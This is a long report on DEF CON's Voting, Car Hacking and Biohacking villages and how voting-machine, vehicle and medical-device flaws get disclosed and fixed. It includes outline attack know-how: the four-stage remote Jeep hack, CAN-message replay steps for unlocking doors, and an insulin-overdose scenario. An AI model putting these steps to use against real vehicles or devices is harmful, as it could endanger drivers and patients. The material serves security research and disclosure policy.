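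A separate Dominion flaw was exploited in Georgia while a patch for it went unused. In 2022 researchers found that the vote-counting software, then used in about 21 states, did not shuffle ballots well enough to keep votes secret. Dominion released a patch the following year. In 2026 Max Springer of Princeton used public records and about $20 of AI credits to reconstruct the order of nearly all in-person ballots in the Georgia counties he studied. According to Gibson, Springer then used one more public record to match about 2,200 votes in two counties to the people who cast them. Georgia responded by sending counties guidance and planning to publish less election data in November.

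### Disclosure policies and an invited test

After 2018, the manufacturers began working with outside researchers, though they never joined the Voting Village on its own terms. On 5 August 2020, Chris Wlaschin of ES&S appeared with a co-founder of the security company Synack at Black Hat, a more corporate security conference held just before DEF CON. ES&S (2020) announced that Synack would test its newest electronic pollbook using a network of more than 1,500 hackers. Wlaschin also described the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, a published promise about how outsiders may report flaws and what legal protection they get.

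This was real progress for ES&S, which had admitted two years earlier that it had no formal way to receive such reports. But neither of its examples involved vote counting. One was the pollbook. The other, which ES&S chose to illustrate its policy, was a flaw in its corporate network that the researcher Jack Cable had reported in January 2020.

The manufacturers took a bigger step in September 2023 with the Election Security Research Forum. The organiser was the election industry group of IT-ISAC, a body through which technology companies share information about security threats. The group dated from August 2018, the month of the angry letters about the village, and took five years to hold its first test. Early on, it invited speakers from the car, aviation and medical industries to explain how they handled reports from researchers.

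IT-ISAC's *ESRF Event Report* (2024) gives a detailed account of the forum, which ran from 18 to 20 September at a MITRE laboratory. ES&S, Hart and Unisyn brought ballot scanners, ballot-marking devices and pollbooks. Computer Weekly put the number of researchers at about 20, while Wlaschin (2023) put it at more than a dozen in *Pilot Program Aims to Further the Security and Transparency of Elections*.

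The researchers had a day and a half with the machines. They could move freely between the companies' rooms, and some companies set aside devices for them to destroy. The researchers started without passwords, but some companies later gave them privileged access so they could imitate a dishonest insider. Giving testers this access is a sensible way to make up for a short test, but the Voting Village could rarely do it because no manufacturer was there to provide it.

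The terms on publication were also fairly generous. Researchers signed no non-disclosure agreement, the companies promised not to take legal action against anyone who followed their policies, and researchers could publish once the company had fixed a flaw or a set period had passed. But some policies asked researchers to stay silent even after 120 days if the company hadn't patched the flaw. IT-ISAC blamed slow certification for this and acknowledged that the right balance was still open to discussion.

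Researchers at the forum found numerous bugs, which the companies were fixing, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). KTVZ, carrying a CNN story, reported that the researchers had tried to stuff ballot boxes and knock pollbooks offline, and that the companies were already adjusting their security in response. IT-ISAC's report gives no total and leaves each company to describe its own results.

The forum had two other limits. An advisory board chose the researchers, and it did not invite anyone who had been involved in litigation related to election technology companies. This appears to have ruled out Halderman and Springall, who had just produced the most important findings in years. The companies also brought only configurations that had not yet been used in an election. This let them repair flaws before certification, when changes are cheapest, but voters learned nothing about the machines they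 would use in 2024. Government Technology reported that testing equipment already in use could have created logistical, regulatory and public image problems.

The organisers hoped to hold a larger forum in 2025. An invited test before release is probably the quickest way to get a flaw fixed, but the public can learn more from an open test of equipment already in use, especially when the manufacturer would prefer not to discuss it.

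### The village from 2020 to 2026

The pandemic moved DEF CON online in 2020, which made things difficult for the voting machine village, where people took hardware apart. By 2024, opened machines were back on the tables, and one touchscreen voting machine was playing a Rick Astley video. Will Baggett, a forensic examiner and former CIA operative, told Nextgov that someone who got close enough to a machine could scramble its tallying with a Bash Bunny, a USB device that runs attack programs. He expected such an attack to be small, but thought that people spreading disinformation could use one incident to discredit a whole system.

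The organisers now had a second audience in mind, people who believed the 2020 election had been stolen. Hursti told Nextgov that anyone who believed in a "secret algorithm" was welcome to come and look for it in the machines. This was a good offer because an open test is one of the few places where a sceptic can examine the equipment without trusting the manufacturer, the state or an expert.

In 2025 the organisers called their talks "Separating Fact From Fiction". DEF CON Voting Village lists a keynote by Debra Bowen, who ordered California's 2007 review as secretary of state, and a hands-on workshop on risk-limiting audits. State officials from Texas and Arizona also spoke, and another session covered efforts by Trump allies in several states to obtain proprietary voting software.

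The most striking demonstration that year used a Georgia ballot-marking device that an Auburn professor had obtained through court-sanctioned access. Gibson reports that it showed how an attacker could alter what the voter saw, the choices the machine marked, or the tally. Blake Evans, of the Georgia secretary of state's office, told her that his colleagues keep track of such findings and that counties store their equipment securely. ES&S had given much the same answer about locks and seals in 2018. The village had begun in 2017 as a place to discover flaws, but this time experts used it to show the public a flaw they had found elsewhere.

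The 2026 village ran from 7 to 9 August, three months before the midterm elections. DEF CON Voting Village's *(Almost) Final Speaker Schedule* (2026) lists two dozen sessions over two days, several of them on internet voting. Wayne Williams gave a keynote on how Colorado created its audits, Springer was due to talk about ballot secrecy, and Springall had another demonstration of the ImageCast X. A Saturday panel was called "Are We Making Things Worse? Election Denialism and Security Research". Its title is a change of tone from 2018, when the organisers told people that one scanner could flip the Electoral College.

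The afternoon before that panel, two executives from a small cybersecurity company had given a talk that made the question very concrete.

### Mojave Research and the Puerto Rico machines

Mojave Research, of Reston, Virginia, had never tested an election system before 2025. It was doing unrelated technical work for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies and was then led by Tulsi Gabbard. That spring, ODNI asked the company to examine, without the manufacturer's oversight, Dominion equipment that Puerto Rico had used in its 2024 elections. Federal officials took the machines in May.

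About ten people worked on the analysis for roughly six weeks. Lyngaas reports in *When they didn’t find fraud while testing a voting machine* that they worked in the basement of the company's chief executive, Jason Wareham. Wareham sent the company's report to ODNI in July 2025.

Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work* gives the fullest account of the findings, drawing on the DEF CON talk. Mojave found at least 12 serious vulnerabilities in commercial software installed on the system, and its researchers exploited five. All 12 were already known and had fixes, in some cases since well before the election, but nobody had installed them. Mojave also found reused passwords, passwords written into the software, disabled firewalls, and badly implemented encryption. Active cellular modems opened a route into software that was supposed to be isolated.

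Manbir Gulati, Mojave's chief technology officer, told the village that these weaknesses were "extensive and largely unacceptable", but said the company had found no evidence that anyone had exploited them or altered a vote. Mojave regarded its report of about 100 pages as preliminary and wanted another six months to a year with the data. It had examined one system from one manufacturer in one jurisdiction. Gulati suspected that other companies' machines had similar problems but had not tested them.

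Some people close to President Trump, who still maintained that he had lost the 2020 election because of fraud, were unhappy that no tampering had been found. Landay, Banco and Stewart reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Kurt Olsen, a lawyer Trump had enlisted to look for foreign interference, wanted to prove that Dominion machines contained malicious code controlled by Venezuela. When Mojave found no trace of such code, Olsen repeatedly told the team that it was "clearly doing it wrong", according to one of the reporters' sources.

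Three sources told Reuters that in September 2025 Olsen sent Trump a message accusing Mojave of serving the "deep state" and secretly taking money from the billionaire George Soros. Wareham, a Republican, answered with financial records and a declaration under penalty of perjury. Soros's foundation said it had never heard of the company.

Meanwhile, Mojave was preparing for more work. Its executives say that officials asked them to grow the team from about 10 people to about 60 and gave them money for equipment. They also say that a contracting officer was finalising a new agreement. Landay and colleagues report that the company and Gabbard briefed senior White House staff on 3 October. That month, during the federal government shutdown, ODNI issued a stop-work order.

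People involved disagree about why Mojave's contract ended. Wareham believes that Mojave's failure to find a "smoking gun" was part of the reason, and says an ODNI official told him that Olsen had led the effort against the company. He concedes he has no direct proof that the White House ordered it. ODNI officials said the contract ended only because Mojave had finished its analysis. Reuters could not independently confirm the reason in an earlier story, *Trump’s ‘Stop the Steal’ lawyer pushed for voter fraud evidence* (2026).

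ODNI's explanation fits the original six-week job, but not why officials had been planning a much larger one. The shutdown might explain a pause, but not why the work didn't restart afterwards. Wareham's version fits the sequence of events better. But much of the evidence for the planned expansion comes from Mojave, which lost a valuable contract and has a reason to blame politics. Wareham and Gulati did say that the ODNI staff overseeing their technical work behaved professionally and never pressed them to write anything untrue.

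Liberty Vote, which bought Dominion's election business in 2025, said it could not comment on the report because it had not received it. Gulati said that Mojave had been in talks with Liberty and that Liberty did not plan to make changes before November 2026. These statements can both be true, since Mojave wrote the report for ODNI, which had not published it. But this is a bad outcome by the standards of coordinated disclosure, because more than a year after the work, the only company that could change the product said it had not seen the findings.

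To get the repairs done, Mojave had recommended testing more machines, creating a task force to advise states on patches, providing money to help install them and penalizing states that refused, according to Landay and colleagues. One source thought the states would need to start by May 2026 to finish before the midterms, but other sources knew of no effort to begin. Wareham has since filed papers to create a Machine Assurance Institute, where researchers and election companies would examine voting equipment together.

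### The request to CISA

ProPublica's *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency*, published in October 2026, reports that a few months into Trump's second term, political appointees at the Department of Homeland Security asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and report back so that the appointees could give the findings to the White House. They told CISA not to alert the manufacturer if it found flaws.

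CISA did not carry out the request. Its staff repeatedly told the appointees that it was impossible, partly because the administration had just laid off the people who could have done it, and the appointees eventually stopped asking. This account comes from two former officials whom ProPublica does not name. One of them feared that the White House would keep the findings "in their back pocket" and use them to invalidate results it didn't like. The official was guessing at motives, but the order not to tell the manufacturer is hard to reconcile with any plan to repair the machine.

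It was also the opposite of what CISA had done with the ImageCast X, when it worked with the researchers and Dominion and then told the public. CISA may not be able to do that again soon. ProPublica reports that the administration has removed more than 1,000 employees, about a third of the agency. Ryan Macias, an election security expert who has consulted for CISA, called the agency "literally nonexistent" in election work from 2025 until mid-September 2026.

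### Political use of real flaws

On 16 July 2026 Trump gave a televised address about "shocking vulnerabilities" in US elections and released declassified documents to support it. ABC News' *Declassified documents touted by Trump* (2026) found that the documents cast doubt on some of his claims and stated that election systems "would be difficult to manipulate". They also showed that China had acquired personal information on about 220 million voters, which is very different from changing votes. Gulati pointed out that much of this information is for sale.

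According to the CISA report released at the same time, the agency's testers had gained full control of some state and local networks within hours or days. The Washington Times piece used this finding to attack the state of election security. Free Speech For People (2026) quoted the same finding and agreed that the weaknesses were serious, but stressed that there was no evidence of vote manipulation in 2020. The group argued that false claims of a stolen election had prompted the false reply that elections are already secure enough.

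Georgia is a plausible example of that reply, since Raffensperger's office pointed to "election deniers" to defend machines whose known flaws it had decided not to patch. After years of conspiracy theories, officials may find it hard to tell a careful researcher from another accuser. The manufacturers have more reason than most to be wary, because their staff faced death threats after the 2020 election.

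Politics can also keep a finding from the public. ODNI wrote a second report of its own on voting machines, and Reuters' *White House delays release of US voting machine study as midterms near* reported in June 2026 that the White House had held it back for months. The report was delayed because some officials feared it would lower voters' confidence, particularly among Republicans, while others thought it did too little to support Trump's claims about the 2020 election. It recommended updating old software, among other measures, and officials inside ODNI had wanted repairs to start in late 2025 so that states could finish before the midterms.

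Security research certainly gives election deniers material. In *Voting Machines Have Real Security Issues* (Nickel, 2026), researchers warned that people could use genuine flaws to support unfounded claims of manipulation. But Olsen held to his Venezuelan theory after a technical team told him there was nothing to it, so more silence from researchers would probably not have changed his mind. It would also have left the patches uninstalled with nobody complaining. The better course is to do what Gulati did at the village and state the lack of evidence of tampering as prominently as the flaws.

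### Which changes came from the village

Virginia's removal of its last paperless voting machines in 2017 is still the clearest case of officials withdrawing equipment because of the voting village. The state had already set a deadline for removing them, but moved it forward because of the news from DEF CON.

Most other states have also given up paperless machines. Gibson attributes this to researchers who exposed the machines' flaws and to the fact that the results could not be audited. The village was part of the pressure for this change from 2017, along with the earlier reviews in California and Ohio and the National Academies' recommendation. Louisiana is the last state that uses paperless machines statewide on election day, and it expects to award a contract for new equipment at the end of 2026.

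A lawsuit led to Dominion's updates for the ImageCast X, and independent researchers prompted the company's ballot secrecy patch. Other fixes followed the 2023 forum, which was the manufacturers' own event. Hart built the Verity Vanguard to meet a new federal standard. Some old models will also come off the certified list for administrative reasons, because under *NOC 26-01* (2026) the EAC now removes systems that no jurisdiction uses and no manufacturer supports.

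The village probably had more influence on how manufacturers treat researchers. Manufacturers formed their industry group in the same month as the 2018 dispute and made a disclosure programme its main goal two months later. The senators' letter to ES&S arrived in the same weeks, so the village wasn't solely responsible, but it had provoked the dispute the senators were writing about. Several researchers at the 2023 forum had also learned about election equipment at the Voting Village. Its findings reached the intelligence agencies indirectly, since ODNI's unpublished report drew on CISA reports that referred to hacking conferences.

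## The Car Hacking Village

The Car Hacking Village is two years older than the Voting Village and had help from a manufacturer in its first summer. The security researchers Robert Leale and Craig Smith founded it in 2015, according to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers warm up to friendly hackers at cybersecurity conference* (2019). A 2016 press release from the village names only Leale, whose Michigan company, CanBusHack, does security research on vehicle networks. It describes the village's main goal as building a community around finding weaknesses in vehicles.

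The Daily Herald's *How you learn to hack a car* describes the first village. Three cars stood in the middle of a Las Vegas ballroom, with rows of used car parts wired to laptops behind them. Organisers said Tesla had supplied one, a Model S, and its panels stayed on. Visitors could take the panels off the other two, which were rentals, to practise reaching the electronics, but the organisers didn't let anyone hack them. People did their hacking at the tables of parts. The carmaker's permission mattered more then than it does now, because the copyright exemption for vehicles was not yet in force.

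Cars are expensive to practise on, and *HackCar* (2024) notes that the cost may keep many researchers out of the field. The village reduces this cost partly by using scrap. At that year's village, Hackaday (2018) found a bench built from a junkyard instrument cluster, an engine computer and an ignition switch, as well as a Ducati motorcycle and some mobility scooters that visitors were trying to make faster. In 2021, Dark Tangent's forum post *Car Hacking Village at DEF CON 29* offered visitors tools to borrow and whole vehicles they could work on without worrying about breaking them.

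Companies provide money and equipment too. Volkswagen, Fiat Chrysler and the suppliers Aptiv and NXP were among the sponsors in 2019.

### The network inside a car

A modern car contains many small computers called electronic control units, each managing a part such as the engine, the brakes or the door locks. They exchange short messages over shared wiring known as the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. Every unit on the bus receives every message. A message carries a number that identifies its subject, such as the locks or the engine speed, and a few bytes of data, but nothing that proves which unit sent it.

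*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) decodes several of these messages on a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. The door lock message has two bytes of data, and the doors lock if the second is 2 and unlock if it is 4. The rev counter message gives the engine speed in its first two bytes and ends with a counter and a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message so that the receiving unit can detect errors. An attacker who has worked out the formula can also calculate a valid checksum.

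The CAN standard does not deal with security. *Towards an Integrated Penetration Testing Environment for the CAN Protocol* (2021) suggests this may be because the standard's designers assumed a car was a closed network. Manufacturers later added Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and mobile connections, so an attacker who takes over a radio may be able to send messages that the brakes or steering will accept. The Jeep's radio was connected to both of the car's CAN networks, including the one used by the brakes and steering.

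Forging a message isn't always enough, because the genuine unit keeps sending its own. On a Toyota Prius, Valasek and Miller could apply the brakes by flooding the network with false messages, since the brake unit acted on whichever version arrived more often. The Jeep was better designed, and its brake unit switched off collision prevention when it received contradictory messages. To turn the Jeep's steering wheel, the researchers first had to silence the parking-assist unit with a diagnostic command, and most units ignore such commands above 5 to 10 mph.

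### Learning to read the messages

The village's main contest is a capture the flag, in which players break into prepared systems to collect hidden tokens. For beginners, the village has also run a smaller contest on a miniature car network. DefCamp's *Car Hacking Village* says that players find the flags by sending, receiving and decoding CAN messages. A typical puzzle of this kind, finding the message that unlocks a door, goes roughly like this:

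1. Connect a laptop to the network and record the traffic while nothing is happening.
2. Press the unlock button several times and look for a message that changes with each press.
3. Send a copy of that message from the laptop. If the door unlocks, it is probably the right one.
4. Change the data one byte at a time to find out what each byte controls.

Smith told the Daily Herald that this involves a lot of observation and trial and error, because each carmaker adds its own code on top of the standard.

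The village has also run a harder version with a real vehicle. In 2019, visitors escaped from a car by working out how to open its boot, lock its doors and control the radio volume and the speed from their computers. The year before, contestants could choose a mock abduction, in which staff blindfolded them, tied them up and left them in the back of an SUV with a countdown running.

A player who unlocks a door from a laptop immediately sees why it matters that CAN messages carry no proof of origin. But the player is already connected to the network by cable, while a remote attacker has to find another way in. Finding one took up much of the work on the Jeep.

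### The Jeep attack and the recall

Charlie Miller, then at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security company IOActive, carried out the best-known car hack, of a Jeep, independently of the village. They presented it in August 2015 at Black Hat and DEF CON. They thanked Leale in their paper, so they had some connection to the village. But the manufacturer had already announced the recall when the first village opened, and the village's part was to put an unpatched copy of the Jeep's entertainment console, Uconnect, on a table for visitors to try.

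Miller and Valasek wanted to answer the objection that an attacker would need physical access to the car, much as election officials later argued about voting machines. In 2010, university researchers had shown that forged CAN messages could stop a car's engine and affect its brakes. Critics replied that anyone close enough to plug in could simply cut a cable. The same researchers broke into a car remotely the following year, but didn't name the car or publish the details. When Miller and Valasek took control of a Ford and a Toyota through a physical connection, Toyota replied that the industry was focused on preventing remote wireless attacks.

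Thieves now also attack cars physically, reaching the CAN bus through parts such as headlights and sending messages that imitate a genuine key, according to *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025).

The remote attack on the Jeep had four main stages:

1. The researchers connected over the mobile network to a port on the car's radio that accepted commands from anyone.
2. They used it to run their own programs on the radio's main chip.
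3. That chip could not send arbitrary CAN messages, so they replaced the software on a second chip that could.
4. They sent forged messages to the other units. At low speed, they could stop the engine, disable the brakes and turn the steering wheel.

The attack worked from anywhere in the United States on an unmodified car. Miller and Valasek reported the flaws to Fiat Chrysler in stages from October 2014, and told the company in March 2015 that they would present them that August. Fiat Chrysler released a patch on 16 July. Five days later, Wired published a story about the attack that described a demonstration on a public highway.

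The company had known about the open port for much longer. FCA US (2015) said in a chronology submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that outside testers had found the vulnerability in January 2014. Fiat Chrysler began building repairs into 2015 models in July 2014, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models got no repair until July 2015. It then planned to offer the update under an extended warranty. NHTSA asked for a safety recall on 21 July, the day of the Wired story, and the company agreed two days later.

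Fiat Chrysler still denied that the flaw was legally a defect. The distinction mattered because US carmakers must notify NHTSA within five days of discovering a flaw that poses an unreasonable risk to safety (Claims Journal, 2015), and the company had waited 18 months.

Hired testers had therefore done their job well, but most of the affected owners were no safer. The Wired story can't have prompted the patch, which came out first, but the company already knew that the researchers would go public in August. Publicity, or the prospect of it, is the most likely reason that a problem the company had handled as a product improvement led to a recall within days.

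NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015) put the number of vehicles at about 1.4 million. The mobile network operator blocked the port remotely, which protected cars from long-range attack without their owners doing anything. Fiat Chrysler also mailed owners a USB stick with new software, which still mattered because, as Valasek and Miller pointed out, an unpatched car remained open to attack from close range. By July 2017, the company had repaired 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles, or nearly 99%, according to its figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). By comparison, Georgia had not installed the update for its ballot-marking devices four years after the federal warning.

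NHTSA also checked whether the problem affected radios that the same supplier, Harman, sold to other carmakers. It closed its inquiry in January 2016 after concluding that those radios were not affected, Fortune (2016) reported.

### How carmakers came to take part

By the time of the first village, Tesla was already paying bug bounties of up to $10,000 to people who reported serious flaws. At DEF CON that year, its chief technology officer, JB Straubel, came up at the end of a talk to thank Marc Rogers and Kevin Mahaffey, who had found flaws in the Model S. Tesla had already released fixes.

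Some hackers disliked this, and Miller complained that the talk felt a bit like an advertisement. Josh Corman, the founder of I Am the Cavalry, a group that presses makers of connected devices to improve their security, was glad that Tesla had come. He worried more that the highway demonstration would make carmakers doubt the hackers' maturity. Miller had a point, since a company gains some good publicity by lending a car whose panels nobody may remove. But Tesla had also fixed the flaws, which matters more to drivers than who took part in the talk.

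Fiat Chrysler changed more. Four years after the recall, it was sponsoring the village and running a bug bounty programme with Bugcrowd, which recruits researchers for such programmes.

NHTSA published its first cybersecurity guidance for carmakers in 2016 and revised it in 2022 as *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*. The guidance recommends that companies create policies for receiving vulnerability reports, according to JD Supra's *NHTSA issues updated cybersecurity best practices for the safety of modern vehicles*. It also recommends that they join Auto-ISAC, through which the car industry shares information about security threats. The guidance is not binding, as the law firm Hunton notes, so carmakers can ignore it more easily than Fiat Chrysler could ignore a recall request.

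It is hard to credit the village with these policies. Tesla's bounty already existed when the village opened, and the recall gave Fiat Chrysler a much stronger reason to change than the village did. The village did give carmakers' staff a regular place to meet researchers. Assaf Harel of Karamba Security, which sells security technology to the industry, told TimesLIVE that hackers had made carmakers aware of problems in their designs, but he meant hackers in general.

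### The 2025 and 2026 contests

In 2025, teams of up to 20 people worked on two Rivian vehicles, a pickup truck and an electric delivery van. PASMAG's *Car Hacking Village 2025* (2025) lists tasks such as unlocking a car without its key, fooling parking sensors and tracing which messages controlled which parts. The organisers had hidden flags in the vehicles' software.

Outside companies also set tasks. In *Hacking Randomized Linux Kernel Images*, Strieb (2025) describes one that his employer, Red Balloon Security, brought that year. Programs request services from an operating system by number, and Red Balloon had shuffled the numbers, so even a player with a working exploit had to guess the right one. The company also ran a version with a cash jackpot at $1 a try, and a team of three eventually won the $300. This ran on simulated hardware, and players were testing Red Balloon's own research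 into a defence.

The 2024 task in the village's contest was closer to the problems of a real car. Players had to trick the secure update system on a Rivian communications module into installing an older version of its software. The M650 ballot scanner, by contrast, accepted older versions without a workaround. First prize that year was a 2021 Tesla.

The South Korean security company AUTOCRYPT won the competition in August 2026 in a field of 83 teams, solving every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours allowed. Its AI agents searched for vulnerabilities in parallel, while its researchers reviewed the findings and decided what to do next. Walford (2026), in *AUTOCRYPT Wins 1st Place DEF CON 34 Car Hacking*, reports that no team had completed the full set before. The company's announcement is less clear and may mean only that AUTOCRYPT was the first to finish that weekend. Walford also says the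 company won in 2022, but AUTOCRYPT calls the 2026 win its first title.

The company had come third the year before and plans to use the same combination of agents and staff in its paid services. Nobody has published an estimate of how its researchers would have done without the agents, so it's unclear from the result how much the AI contributed. The result also complicates the contest's use as training, because a high score is now a less clear measure of the team members' own skills.

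### Training, tools and fixed flaws

The strongest argument for the village is that it trains beginners, giving them equipment they could not easily afford and someone to explain it. DEF CON's *Car Hacking Village CTF* calls it the focal point for new hackers entering the car industry, but that is the organisers' own description, and there seem to be no public figures on how many visitors later took jobs in the industry. Some contestants already work in it. A team from the carmaker NIO won the contest in 2017 (Krivevski, 2017).

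Other routes into the field also make the village's share hard to measure. The CyberAuto Challenge, a training event for students, is older than the village and marked its 15th year in 2026. Ford lent it two buildings, and Auto-ISAC was a sponsor. The most famous recruits, Miller and Valasek, made their names through their own research. *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* (Miller and Valasek, 2025) gives their affiliation as General Motors.

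The village has helped spread car-hacking tools. In 2018, visitors could try Carloop and CanCat, two open-source devices for connecting a computer to a car's network. The village's electronic badges also work as hacking tools, and it gives some away at CODE BLUE, a security conference in Japan. Before the village began this work, Miller and Valasek had published a free set of tools, funded by a 2012 DARPA grant. They say NHTSA has used those tools for testing.

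There is very little evidence that the village gets flaws fixed. There seems to be no public record of a carmaker repairing a vulnerability that visitors found there in a production car. Such repairs may have happened privately, since Smith said in 2015 that he advised several carmakers under non-disclosure agreements. The contest provides little evidence either way, because its organisers prepare the puzzles and already know the answers.

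Pwn2Own Automotive, a separate contest, pays researchers for flaws that are new to the manufacturer. On the first day of the January 2026 contest, the organisers paid $516,500 for 37 such flaws (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*). Childs told Auto Connected Car News (*Hackers Win Over $1Million Found Vulnerabilites in EV Chargers, AGL, Tesla, Alpine*, 2026) that such contests warn manufacturers early about where to strengthen their defences. The village has no comparable count, and a carmaker that wants its current products tested has more reason to go to Pwn2Own.

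## The Biohacking Village and its medical device lab

The Biohacking Village is DEF CON's section for medicine and biology. In its Device Lab, manufacturers provide their own heart devices, drug pumps and hospital systems and send staff to work alongside the hackers. Unlike the Car Hacking Village, the Device Lab has led to publicly recorded repairs, at least four of them.

### From do-it-yourself biology to hospital equipment

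The village began in 2014, according to its own description in Motherbase's *Biohacking Village*. Its early interests were broad. The Kurzweil Library's *DEF CON Biohacking Village* (2017) lists do-it-yourself biology, transhumanism and "grinders" (people who implant electronics in their own bodies) alongside a medical device hackathon. That year's theme was "Medical Industry Disrupt", and the organisers complained that doctors had been on a pedestal for too long.

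The device lab grew out of a medical device village held in July 2017, on the same weekend as the first Voting Village. I Am The Cavalry, Josh Corman's volunteer group, organised it with the Biohacking Village and the IoT Village, which covers internet-connected products in general. The group wanted a "high-trust, high-collaboration environment" for researchers, manufacturers and doctors. It had already written a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices, a set of security principles for the industry.

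Relations had been much worse a few years earlier. In 2011 the researcher Jay Radcliffe showed at Black Hat that he could hack his own insulin pump. Medtronic, which made the pump, and the wider industry responded fiercely, Marks recalls in *The Cybersecurity 202*, an August 2019 Washington Post article. Most companies suspected that hackers were either exaggerating the dangers or giving criminals a guide to hurting patients. Suzanne Schwartz, who led device security work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, told Marks that researchers at the time felt they had no other way to get the industry's attention.

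The Parallax's *Yes, your life-saving medical devices can be hacked* gives the example of a pump set to deliver 0.2 milligrams of insulin an hour. An attacker who changed that to 20 milligrams every two seconds would soon kill the patient. Aditya Gupta, who runs the security company Attify, told The Parallax that the most common flaw in medical devices was the radio replay, in which an attacker records a genuine command and resends it later, and the device can't distinguish the copy from the original.

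Researchers and manufacturers were still arguing in 2018. Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts had told Medtronic about a flaw in one of its pacemaker systems in January 2017, and according to Security Affairs, the company took more than a year to publish a security bulletin. FDA staff attended the pair's demonstration at Black Hat, and in an article carried by Jewish World Review, Rios praised the agency for making clear that the attack could really happen. The FDA also sent staff to that summer's device lab at DEF CON, where they tested equipment with manufacturers and hackers.

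### We Heart Hackers

On 29 January 2019 the head of the FDA asked manufacturers to bring their products to DEF CON by volunteering for what he called the "We 'HEART' Hackers Challenge" (Gottlieb, 2019, *Remarks at the Public Workshop on Content of Premarket Submissions*). He said the FDA would take part again that August. The agency set up a web page naming the companies that agreed. Schwartz compared the campaign to the ice bucket challenge, in which people publicly dared each other to raise money for research into a nerve disease.

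Ten manufacturers brought 40 devices that summer, and Marks expected hundreds of hackers to test them. He put the previous year's total at about 10 devices, while Goldsack put it at five in *DiMe at DEF CON 27*, an account for the Digital Medicine Society. By either count, the number of devices had grown at least fourfold in a year. Cal Poly (2019) reports more than 5,000 visitors to the whole Biohacking Village in 2018, but that figure doesn't show how many tested a device.

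Medtronic was among the ten and brought a newer generation of the insulin pump line that Radcliffe had hacked eight years earlier. Philips (2019) announced that it would also attend. Michael McNeil, Philips's head of product security, thought the medical device industry was 10 to 15 years behind industries such as finance.

Abbott, another manufacturer, paid for a mock hospital with a pharmacy, a laboratory, an operating room, a radiology department and a neonatal unit. California Polytechnic State University designed and built it. Abbott's *Device Cybersecurity* (2019) records that the company also brought doctors to explain how they use the equipment and how they talk to patients about its security. This helps hackers, who may know how to crash a monitor but not what a nurse would do when it goes blank. In the village's capture-the-flag contest, players defended a hospital against an attack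 that got worse over the weekend, whereas players in the car contest mostly attacked.

The FDA's request was probably the main reason the lab grew so quickly. The agency decides whether a company may sell a device, so companies have reason to accept even a voluntary invitation from its commissioner. The senators who wrote to ES&S in 2018 had no such power over its voting machines. Attitudes also differed, since even Chris Wlaschin of ES&S had taken an interest in the medical device village.

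### What each side agrees to

Biohacking Village's *Call for Devices* sets out the terms for the lab, which work like this:

1. The manufacturer brings a product to its own space in the lab. Its staff answer questions, teach researchers how the device works and assess possible flaws as they come up.
2. The researcher pledges to act in the best interest of patients and to report flaws to the manufacturer in good faith. The researcher is also expected to follow the manufacturer's published disclosure policy.
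3. The researcher reports a suspected flaw directly to the manufacturer. Volunteers from the FDA, the Department of Homeland Security, MITRE and CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, are there to help.
4. The manufacturer investigates and repairs the flaw, and the two sides publish it on the schedule in the manufacturer's policy.

The organisers' terms set no common deadline for publication, so a researcher who reports similar flaws to two companies may be free to discuss one months before the other.

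Visitors may also bring their own devices. They should still report flaws under the manufacturer's policy "where possible", a sensible allowance for old equipment whose maker has no policy or has gone out of business.

The lab falls somewhere between an open test and an invited one. Anyone at DEF CON who takes the pledge can join without being vetted by the manufacturers, but the manufacturers choose which of their products to provide. The election industry's 2023 forum was much more restrictive, with hand-picked researchers.

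### Four flaws in a heart monitoring system

In August 2025 Medtronic brought its CareLink Network to the lab. CareLink is a web application that doctors use to monitor patients' pacemakers and defibrillators remotely. The company supplied a non-production version so hackers could attack it without affecting anyone's care.

They found four vulnerabilities. Medtronic (2025) explains that, under certain circumstances, an attacker could use web requests to find out who had accounts, work out valid passwords and see information about users. The public record of the password flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12995* (2025), describes a brute-force attack, in which someone without an account tries passwords until one works. It rates the flaw's severity as high, at 8.1 out of 10.

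Medtronic published the flaws on 4 December 2025, about four months after the conference, and thanked the researchers at the village. It fixed the flaws in a software release the same month, and doctors and patients did not need to install anything.

The company stated that the flaws could not directly harm patients because they were in the non-medical part of the system. Such flaws can still have high severity scores, because the scores measure how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and what it does to a computer system, and reflect little of the risk to patients. A flaw that exposes a thousand email addresses can score higher than one that makes a pump slightly inaccurate. The FDA had devoted a panel to this problem at its January 2019 workshop.

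Four months is much quicker than the year or more that Rios and Butts waited, but the two cases are hard to compare. Medtronic could update a web application centrally, while the earlier flaw involved equipment that changes implant settings. The company had also had eight years to improve its procedures. CareLink shows that the lab's process can work from start to finish in an easy case.

### Section 524B and the FDA's guidance

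In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a firmer legal basis for requiring manufacturers to deal with flaws. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to anyone who asks the agency for permission to sell a "cyber device". This is roughly a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The application must include three things:

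- a plan to find and address flaws "in a reasonable time" once the device is on the market, which, as the text at FindLaw shows, has to cover coordinated disclosure;
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, along with updates and patches after it goes on sale;
- a software bill of materials, which lists the software components inside the product.

The manufacturer of a new connected device therefore needs a procedure for handling reports from outsiders. But the law doesn't give researchers a right to test a device, and it doesn't specify how many days count as "a reasonable time."

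It also does little about older equipment. The duty applies when a company submits an application to the FDA, so it does not cover a pump that a hospital bought in 2010 unless the manufacturer submits a new one. Gottlieb had called these older devices one of the most critical problems in the field, because hospitals expect to keep them for years or decades and many were never designed to receive timely updates.

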